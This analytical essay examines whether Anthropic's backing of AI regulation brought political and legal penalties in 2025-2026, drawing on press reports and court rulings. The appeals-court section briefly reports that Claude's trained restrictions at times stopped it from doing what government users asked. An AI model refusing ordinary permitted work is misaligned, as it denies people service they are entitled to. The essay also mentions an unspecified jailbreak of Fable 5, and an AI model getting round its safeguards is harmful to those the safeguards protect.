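In a longer post that Mowshowitz quoted, Krishnan asked safety organizations how many of their employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10%, and how often they talked to people who use and sell AI. He wondered why so much of the money for forecasts of AI progress came from funders such as Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. He also imagined an analyst in 1997 concluding from a risk study that Google's search algorithm threatened mankind. Mowshowitz replied that almost nobody had raised such alarms about search engines, whereas many people had worried about advanced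 AI long before it arrived. Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded more than Mowshowitz did, agreeing that parts of the field had at times relied too heavily on very short timelines and very high probabilities of disaster, and that forecasters had not always drawn on a wide enough range of expertise.

Krishnan's complaint is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. Ideologues believe what they say, so evidence that Anthropic's staff are ideologues counts against the idea that their fear is a commercial tactic. Both could be true if, for instance, calculating executives were using sincere employees, but neither official argued that. Sacks himself soon moved towards the ideological complaint. On 20 October he wrote that the "real issue" was an agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states, as CNBC's *Anthropic CEO disputes Trump AI czar David Sacks' claims* (2025) reported. SB 53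 concerns catastrophic risks and what developers disclose about them, not the political slant of chatbots.

### Did the White House single out Anthropic?

In *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, a Bloomberg column published on 15 October, Dave Lee (2025) described Sacks's post as the latest expression of a frustration that had been building for months. Sacks denied the next day that he was targeting anyone. "Nothing could be further from the truth," he wrote, pointing out that the White House had recently approved Claude for use across the government. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* quoted him as saying that Anthropic had chosen to "position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration".

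Sacks gave several examples of this hostility. They appear in *As Anthropic tries to maintain up with OpenAI*, a reworded copy of a CNBC article from that week:

- Amodei had compared Trump to a feudal warlord during the 2024 campaign, in which he supported Kamala Harris.
- Anthropic had published opinion pieces against the moratorium and against parts of the administration's policy on the Middle East and chip exports.
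- It had hired senior officials from the Biden administration to lead its government relations.

Only the pieces on the moratorium concern AI regulation. The remark about a warlord came before the moratorium and SB 53. A separate dispute concerned Anthropic's terms of use, which forbade domestic surveillance. The company had turned down requests from contractors working with the FBI and the Secret Service. According to eWeek, senior officials complained to Semafor that Anthropic was passing moral judgment on law enforcement.

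This makes the political cost of supporting regulation hard to isolate. If officials disliked Anthropic mainly for Amodei's politics and its limits on surveillance, another developer could have endorsed SB 53 and suffered much less. But a company that knew it was already unpopular had more reason to expect trouble when it backed another policy the White House opposed.

### What rivals and investors said

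Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic on 20 October as "one of the good guys". In the same thread he disclosed that Greylock, the venture firm where he is a partner, had invested in the company. CNBC noted that he also held shares in OpenAI. His post praised OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic. He had a financial reason to defend the leading developers generally and a political reason to argue with Sacks.

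Hoffman had also written that some unnamed laboratories disregarded safety and released "bots that sometimes go full-fascist", which readers took as a reference to Elon Musk's xAI. Sacks responded by calling Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk replied to Sacks, "Indeed". Press accounts treated this as an endorsement of Sacks. 404 Media placed the reply under the attack on Hoffman, so it shows that Musk sided with Sacks in that quarrel but is weak evidence of whether he accepted the accusation of regulatory capture. Musk also stood to benefit from any damage to Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI.

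According to CNBC, the venture investor Keith Rabois, whose husband worked in the administration, argued that if Anthropic believed its own warnings, it could shut down and then lobby. His argument assumes that closing one company would make AI safer. Anthropic's founders could believe that a rival would take its place, so closing would give up their influence without making AI safer. That belief might be wrong, or convenient, but they could hold it and still fear the technology.

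Some critics who worry about AI more than Anthropic does thought the company was sincere but still at fault. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were genuinely concerned. He objected that by building AI anyway they made it acceptable for everyone else to do so, and that the company benefited from presenting safety as a problem. Albergotti himself concluded, from long experience of corporate spin, that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". His judgment of their character has some value because he had covered the company's lobbying critically in May, but it can't show what Anthropic would do if its interests conflicted with its beliefs.

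According to CNBC, OpenAI had lobbied for lighter rules on AI. It said that it could "live with" SB 53, but only after the bill had passed, as The Decoder noted. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied to Sacks that it was "obvious" Anthropic's people were sincere. Zeff (2025), however, reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had separately suggested that week that certain safety advocates were serving themselves or hidden billionaire backers. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers and had worked to become a partner of the White House. Altman was warmer in February 2026, when he told CNBC that he mostly trusted Anthropic and thought "they really do care about safety", as PBS reported. Praise from a competitor is better evidence than praise from an investor, although by then the two companies shared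 an interest in resisting the Pentagon's demands.

Reports of the quarrel by CNBC, Axios and 404 Media quoted neither Nvidia nor the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz on Sacks's charge, though both had interests in the outcome. Nvidia sold Anthropic chips that Anthropic couldn't do without, but it also wanted to sell chips to China, which Anthropic was lobbying to prevent. Nvidia had reason to keep quiet, since attacking Anthropic would offend a customer and defending it might offend the White House. Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's former firm, invests in the kind of startup that Sacks said he was protecting.

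### Amodei's statement

On 21 October Amodei published a long statement about "inaccurate claims" concerning Anthropic's policies. It didn't name Sacks or mention Clark's essay.

Amodei agreed that one federal standard would be better than a patchwork of state laws, which was most of Sacks's case against state regulation. He described this as the company's longstanding position. He also acknowledged that no AI model is politically balanced in every reply, that models learn in ways nobody fully understands, and that developers are "never fully in control of their outputs". The point about control was close to Clark's argument, though Amodei did not describe AI systems as creatures or express fear of them.

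He stood by the company's opposition to the moratorium and its support for SB 53, saying that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He replied to the charge that Anthropic was hurting startups by saying that it sold to tens of thousands of them and worked with hundreds of accelerators and venture firms, so damaging them would make no sense. This is a good answer for startups that build products on Claude, but it doesn't cover those that want to train competing models, which are the ones a capture strategy would target.

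He defended Anthropic's hiring by saying that every major AI company employed people from both parties. He answered the claim that Claude was unusually biased by citing a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found an earlier Claude model less biased than most competitors' models. He also cited a Stanford study in which users had perceived many models from other companies as more slanted.

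His sharpest disagreement with the administration was about China. He wrote that the real danger to American leadership was selling advanced chips to Chinese data centres, not a state law that applied only to the largest companies. He named two Republican senators who agreed with him, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley. He added that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that refused to sell its services to companies under Chinese control, at a significant cost in revenue. He shared the administration's aim of beating China, and The Decoder described his hard line as closely following Trump's policy, but the administration had agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip there in return for 15% of the revenue.

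Much of the rest of the statement seems meant to please the administration. Amodei opened by agreeing with Vice President JD Vance and closed by quoting him. He recalled Anthropic's praise for the AI Action Plan, its support for expanding energy supply, and a "good conversation" with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. He mentioned that colleagues had attended White House events on health care and education, and that former Trump officials sat on an advisory council. He referred to the Defense Department by the administration's new name, the Department of War. 404 Media called all this grovelling and said its purpose was to calm investors. Amodei promised honesty about AI's risks, but he did not explain how AI might cause a catastrophe, the subject of the essay that had started the quarrel.

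### November and December

Sacks wasn't appeased, and in November he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion plot by billionaires connected to effective altruism (Fortune, 10 November 2025). Days later Anthropic published its work on making Claude politically even-handed. Fortune (2025) presented this as a company having to prove its neutrality. Anthropic said it had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, before the dispute, but the timing of the publication suggests that the company wanted officials to know about it.

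On 4 December Amodei met administration officials and a bipartisan group of senators in Washington. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reported that they discussed AI policy, export controls and why the United States and allied democracies had to win the AI race. A company spokesperson called the talks "productive and substantive". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was in Washington the same week, arguing against export controls to Trump and Republican lawmakers. Amodei was therefore trying to repair the relationship with the administration while still arguing for a policy that one of its favoured companies opposed.

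### Whether Anthropic backed down

The argument that Anthropic gave way is based on its change in tone. Clark had written in October that he was deeply afraid, and by December the company was describing its meetings in terms of winning a race. Its chief executive had praised the president's plan and quoted the vice president with approval, and the company no longer warned of catastrophe in its replies to the government. Speaking less about AI's dangers is a real concession for a company that says the public should hear about them, because one of its political aims is to have officials take them seriously.

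But Anthropic's policies hadn't changed. Axios judged that the company was holding to them while being forced into damage control. The friendly tone also had precedents. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* noted that Amodei had spoken in favour of the administration's relaxed approach to regulation in September, before Sacks's post, and Clark had offered to cooperate as soon as Sacks attacked. Anthropic had been mixing praise for the government with disagreement for some time, and in late October it greatly increased the share of praise.

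On this evidence, Anthropic held its position and tried to limit the political damage. A sincere company could do that, since flattering an official does not weaken SB 53, but an insincere one would do it too. A choice between the policy and its relationship with the administration would have been a useful test of Anthropic's sincerity, but the October statement didn't require one. Newsom had already signed SB 53, and the Senate had removed the moratorium in July. Renouncing its support for the bill or its opposition to the moratorium would have changed nothing in law and would have embarrassed Anthropic in front of its staff and customers, so even a company that regretted its endorsement might have defended it.

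### What Anthropic had lost by the end of 2025

Most of the damage to Anthropic by then came from officials' accusations. Sacks, the official in charge of AI policy, had accused the company of deceiving the public for profit, and a second official had accused its allies of ideological manipulation. Fortune (2026) reported the following June that Sacks kept repeating his charge after he left the czar's post. Amodei and his staff had spent time responding to the accusations, and nobody outside the company knows how much business the accusations discouraged.

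CNBC reported that in mid-October Anthropic still had its $200 million defence agreement and federal agencies could still buy Claude for $1. FedScoop reported that dozens of agencies had expressed interest in that offer. Interest at that price brings in no money, but it suggests that civil servants had not taken Sacks's post as an instruction to avoid the company.

Investors had not pulled out either. Anthropic was worth $183 billion when Sacks attacked it, three times its value in May. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the partners that had put billions into the company by February 2026 (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and all three also supplied the military and so had government business to protect. *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (Axios, 2026) describes a threat to investors' money from the later dispute with the Pentagon. The business also kept expanding. A Fortune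 profile put its staff at about 2,300, up from fewer than 200 in late 2023, and reported new offices in Paris and Tokyo since September.

Anthropic's access to officials had suffered more than its finances, though some of that loss predated the October quarrel. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* noted that Amodei was absent when Trump hosted the chief executives of companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI at dinner in early September. Axios wrote that he was ceding ground to his rivals by missing such events, which made his absence sound like a choice, but Anthropic confirmed to The Information that he had not been invited. The dinner took place more than a month before Clark published his essay, so the essay can't explain the snub, though the campaign against the moratorium might. Officials were still willing to meet Amodei in December.

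## Government penalties, and which of them followed from support for regulation

In 2026 the Trump administration went from criticizing Anthropic to penalizing it. In February the president ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. In June the Commerce Department restricted its two newest models. These penalties followed from Anthropic's support for regulation only if officials would have treated the company better had it stayed out of the arguments over AI law. *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan's (2026) account for Fortune, makes them look like a consequence of that support by presenting them as a sequence that started with Sacks's accusation of October 2025.

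### The talks over military use

Anthropic sued over the February measures. In August, a federal judge's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) set out the history of the talks, most of it undisputed. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself.

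In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, which extended the demand to all suppliers.

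Amodei exchanged drafts by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The emails were polite, but both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and the press quoted Hegseth as saying he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

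Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

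### The order and the two designations

Trump posted his order on the afternoon of 27 February. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that had tried to "strong-arm" the military, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out its products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began ending their use of Claude. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government had never applied the designation to an American business.

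The Pentagon used two statutes, and Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that each was the basis for a separate designation. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
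| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Bar contracts with a supplier and subcontracts that use it |
| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld, 2–1 (25 September 2026) |

Neither statute supported the boycott Hegseth had announced. Amodei said that Section 3252 covered only the direct use of Claude in Pentagon contracts (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department later argued similarly in court, saying that military contractors could still use Claude for other work. The government eventually conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the boycott.

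### The losses Anthropic claimed

Anthropic told the California court that the measures, if left fully in place, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by "50–100 percent", and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". It said that one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and that more than a hundred business customers had asked what dealing with Anthropic might now mean for them.

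The figure in the billions is a forecast, and Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it needed to show serious harm to win its case. Most of the measures on which the forecast was based were in force for only four weeks, until the California court suspended the presidential order, the boycott and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March. The government later argued that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but the judge gave this little weight because the suspension had by then removed most of the pressure.

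The Section 4713 designation stayed in force after the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend it. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of lawsuits, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, reported that the Pentagon said in June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic lost its contracts. According to the Clearinghouse entry, the Pentagon cancelled them in March. But months later, government lawyers told the California court that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

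### The California ruling

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids officials to punish a company for what it says. In the California court, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the penalties. The government could still win by proving that it would have imposed the same penalties anyway.

On 27 August the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Much of the judge's reasoning rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, the only analysis behind the Section 3252 designation. Michael wrote that Anthropic had gone from a manageable negotiating problem to an unacceptable threat, partly because it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had likewise attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. The judge concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic.

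The government's conduct also undercut its claim to fear sabotage. Three days before Hegseth declared Anthropic a danger, he had threatened to declare it essential to national defence. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. According to the memo, Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the company showed that it couldn't reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and government lawyers dropped the point. They argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws, which is a risk with any developer's model.

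The judge also found that the designation broke the statute. Congress had written Section 3252 to deal with covert attacks by adversaries, and Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. Hegseth had not explained to Congress why milder measures wouldn't work, as the law required. The government had also violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to answer the charge beforehand.

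The judge considered what Anthropic had said in the argument over military use. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, the text of the March decision, describes that speech as criticism of "the government's contracting position in the press". The August ruling described it somewhat more broadly, as speech about the proper limits on the government's use of advanced AI. Neither decision found that officials had punished Anthropic for endorsing SB 53 or opposing the moratorium. Anthropic had also argued that the government retaliated against it for petitioning, a constitutional right that covers lobbying, but the judge did not decide that claim.

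### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had ample grounds to treat Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation abroad. The California judge had considered such incidents much less serious. One involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the military operation, and Amodei had then told the Pentagon that he had no objection.

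Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. He relied on the timing, in an argument that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces at length. Anthropic had called for safety restrictions since its founding, yet the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 or 2025 and included it in the $200 million award of July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term.

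Katsas also wrote that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing the term, not for "the company's support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she didn't reach the question of speech. But she had joined the April order, which also named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

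The courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing its terms or for criticizing them in public. Both explanations concern the military use of Claude, so under either one, a developer that had never taken a position on AI law could have suffered the same penalties. The rulings are strong evidence that the penalties did not follow from Anthropic's support for regulation, but they have limits. The California judge did not need to decide whether lobbying played a part. Katsas reviewed the Pentagon's decision, not Trump's order to the rest of the government. And a court looking for the cause of a single decision could easily miss a grievance that made officials harsher but was not the reason they acted.

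On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the designation stood. The government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides had agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

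### The June restrictions

The Commerce Department's action began with a finding by Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic had said that its Mythos models were too good at hacking for general release, and on 9 June it launched Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another matter. They urged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of other developers' models worried him too.

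The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Shortly after 5 p.m. the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring government approval before any user abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The legal basis was US export control rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the restriction covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

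Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed those powers for AI systems that people use over the internet. Roytburg reported that dozens of security executives protested in a joint letter that any model able to write secure code could do what had alarmed the government. Talks in Washington ended on 16 June without agreement. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and develop a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

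This sequence of events involved no bill or endorsement. Officials also had security reasons for distrusting Anthropic that predated Fable. The company had given them a list of 111 organizations that would receive Mythos, then told them it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cited. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

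Anthropic said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same information without any jailbreak, yet the government took no action against those models. If so, officials treated Anthropic more harshly than its competitors, which might be explained by old resentments, the list of Mythos users, or Anthropic's own statements about how dangerous its models were. The warnings therefore seem to have harmed the company somewhat, but it could have issued them without supporting any law. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of spreading fear, wrote that the problem was "serious" but "should be easily resolved".

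### Amodei's leaked memo

The best-known claim that support for regulation caused the penalties comes from Amodei. He made it in a memo to his staff on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties and while OpenAI was announcing its own agreement with the department. The Information published the memo on 4 March. Amodei wrote, as quoted in Tangermann's *Dario Amodei Says Trump Is Mad*, that the "real reasons" the administration disliked Anthropic were that it hadn't donated to Trump and hadn't offered him "dictator-style praise", as he said Altman had. Other reasons he gave were that "we have supported AI regulation, which is against their agenda", that the company had told the truth about issues such as job losses, and that it had kept to its red lines.

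On 5 March Amodei apologized for the memo's tone. He said he had written it in a chaotic few hours and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". In the apology, he didn't say whether he had changed his mind about any of the causes the memo listed.

The memo is better evidence of what Amodei believed in February 2026 than of why Hegseth acted. It has some value on the second question, because Amodei had negotiated with Michael for almost three months, had met Hegseth three days earlier, and was more candid with his staff than he usually was in public. But he had no direct knowledge of why officials acted. He also had a motive to give a flattering account, because his staff had just seen a rival take the contract, and every cause he listed made Anthropic look principled. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, thought the memo was certain to leak, and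 if Amodei thought so too, it was less private than it looked. Amodei also listed at least five causes without saying how much each mattered.

The leak of the memo may have caused some damage of its own. Albergotti reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that it infuriated the administration and encouraged it to follow through on the designation. The dates fit that account poorly, since Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March and the Northern District of California found no sign that officials knew of the memo by then. The timing of the leak fits the collapse of the talks better. On the morning of 4 March, Michael thought a deal was close, and about a day later he announced that there was no active negotiation.

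### Separating the causes

By the end of February, officials had at least seven possible reasons to dislike Anthropic. The table compares these reasons with Trump's and Hegseth's posts and with the passages of Michael's memo that the California court quoted.

| Possible cause | When it arose | Did officials cite it when they imposed the February penalties? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | In force throughout; final refusal to drop them on 26 February 2026 | Yes, in all three documents |
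| Public criticism of the Pentagon's position | January and February 2026 | Yes, by Hegseth and Michael |
| Support for AI regulation | May 2025 (moratorium) and September 2025 (SB 53) | No |
| Views on chip exports | 2025 | No |
| Amodei's criticism of Trump | 2024 campaign | Not specifically, though Trump called the company "radical left" |
| Hiring of Biden officials | By May 2025 | No |
| No donations to Trump | Throughout | No |

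The timing strongly suggests that the penalties followed from the dispute over military use. Anthropic was lobbying against the moratorium in May 2025, and two months later the Pentagon awarded it the $200 million agreement. It endorsed SB 53 in September, and that autumn the Pentagon was trying to use Claude more widely. The chip exports, the hiring and Amodei's remarks about Trump had also been known for some time by then. The limits on military use went back even further, but they had been tolerated until Hegseth's January instruction made them a breach of policy. The penalties came one day after Amodei's public refusal.

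Official statements need more caution, because a government lawyer would never concede the case by admitting that the Pentagon had punished a company for lobbying. But Trump and Hegseth didn't seem to be following legal advice in their posts, which later helped Anthropic in court. Sacks had complained openly about state regulation in October, so if Hegseth had been angry about it too, he could have said so. The closest link to regulation is Hegseth's sneer at "effective altruism", the movement that Krishnan and Sacks had blamed for the push to regulate AI. It suggests that he had adopted their view of the company, but he invoked the movement to explain Anthropic's terms of service.

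OpenAI is the obvious company to compare with Anthropic, but the comparison is of limited use because the two differed in almost every respect that might matter. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" term and got a contract. But its president, Greg Brockman, had also given $25 million to a pro-Trump political fund, Altman had given $1 million to the inauguration, and the company had lobbied for lighter regulation. A better comparison would be a developer that endorsed SB 53 and accepted the Pentagon's terms, or one that stayed out of the regulatory debate and refused them, but no major developer did either.

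OpenAI's renegotiation of its deal suggests that goodwill mattered. Nolan reported that after critics objected to the agreement, OpenAI renegotiated it to add further limits on intelligence agencies' use of its models. The Pentagon was willing, then, to bargain over surveillance with a company it liked. But it was also still bargaining with Anthropic on 4 March, so this is only weak evidence that officials would not have punished Anthropic's refusal if they had liked the company better.

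### How much of the cost came from backing regulation

Only part of the harm clearly followed from Anthropic's support for regulation. That part was the anger of White House staff over the moratorium, the attacks of October 2025 and the time executives spent answering them. Anthropic probably lost some access to officials for the same reason.

The loss of the Pentagon's own business did not follow from support for regulation. After Hegseth's January instruction, any supplier that refused the "any lawful use" term stood to lose its contract, whatever it thought of SB 53. The discovery that set off the June restrictions did not follow from that support either, since Amazon's researchers would have found the jailbreak without it.

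It is uncertain whether support for regulation led the government to go further than those disputes required. The Pentagon could have ended its contract, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. Instead Trump banned Anthropic from agencies that have nothing to do with war, and Hegseth tried to cut it off from every military contractor. In June the government could have given the company days to repair Fable instead of 90 minutes. The California judge thought that officials went so far in February because Anthropic had criticized them publicly. Anthropic's support for regulation may have added to their anger, as may the lack of donations and Amodei's remarks about Trump. If that support explains all of the excess, it could have cost the company billions of dollars by its own forecast, although the March injunction stopped most of it within a month. If it explains none, backing regulation did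 little more than damage Anthropic's relations with a few officials. The evidence fits the lower end better, since no official linked the penalties to Anthropic's support for regulation and the Pentagon had overlooked that support for most of a year.

Anthropic's refusal in February is a clearer case of a company knowingly accepting a penalty, because Hegseth had told Amodei what would happen if it refused. But the refusal shows Anthropic's commitment to its limits on the use of Claude rather than its support for regulation, since a developer could refuse to help with mass surveillance and still oppose every law that would bind it.

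### What Anthropic could have foreseen

Only the penalties that Anthropic expected on 8 September 2025 matter for judging its endorsement of SB 53. By then White House staff had been complaining about the company for months, and Trump had left Amodei off the guest list for his dinner with technology executives. Anthropic could easily have predicted more hostility of that kind, and could reasonably have feared that senior officials would attack it by name.

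There were far fewer signs of formal penalties. In the previous three months the government had cleared Claude for its most sensitive unclassified work, awarded Anthropic the Pentagon agreement and arranged to offer Claude to all three branches of government. Hegseth issued his instruction on contract terms four months later. No administration had used the supply-chain designation against an American company, and Fable 5 did not yet exist.

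A cautious executive might still have allowed for a small risk of a severe penalty. If endorsing the bill raised the chance of a $3 billion penalty by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $30 million, or about a day and a half of revenue at the rate Amodei gave that October. The penalty and probability are invented, but the probability would have to be far higher before the events of 2026 could make the endorsement look costly. Anthropic's position was different after February 2026. By then Amodei had told his staff that supporting regulation was one reason the government disliked the company. Whether or not he was right, he had reason to expect that further support would cost more.

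## What Anthropic spent and what it gained

Besides bearing the penalties that officials imposed in 2026, Anthropic chose to give $40 million that year to a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. Its revenue meanwhile grew almost tenfold in a year, and in November it sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. This commercial success counts as a private gain from backing regulation only if the company would not have had it anyway.

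### The gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic announced its first gift in February 2026, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit founded by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. The company explained in Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations on the other side and that few groups were mobilizing people who understood what was at stake.

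US law lets a nonprofit of this type campaign on issues without naming its donors. Public First Action also has three affiliated super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One supports Republicans, one Democrats and one both. On 22 July Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic was doubling its donation. The company said increasingly powerful models, including its own Mythos, had prompted the decision.

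Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that it not be used to influence the election of any candidate. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reported that neither side had disclosed this condition, even though Bloomberg, the Washington Post and Transformer had all assumed that Anthropic was paying for super PACs. Anthropic's announcement had been vague. Transformer thought the confusion probably helped Public First, because the apparent backing of a rich company made it look like a credible counterweight to its opponents.

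The condition means that the $40 million doesn't belong in any total of election spending. The condition's practical effect is harder to judge, because a group that can pay for its policy work with Anthropic's money can put more of its other donors' money into elections. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million. On Public First's own figures, then, Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of the money, although Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's project tracking political money, describes the network as "funded chiefly" by the company.

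People at Anthropic also gave their own money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal election records for The Intercept, reported that Amodei donated $1 million to the Public First network. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) found that a few employees of Anthropic and the software company Adobe gave between $1,000 and $100,000 to the Republican super PAC in the first quarter.

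In April, Anthropic set up a corporate political action committee called AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates in both parties. Employees fund it through voluntary contributions, which federal law caps at $5,000 per person a year. Many large corporations have such committees to support politicians who favour their interests, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) pointed out, so AnthroPAC is not evidence of an unusual concern for safety.

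### Leading the Future

The main opposing network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, its largest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $12.5 million each.

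Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported. Citation Needed's tracker shows $80.8 million in contributions to the network's super PACs. The larger figure includes nonprofit affiliates, at least one of which does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders can't check that total.

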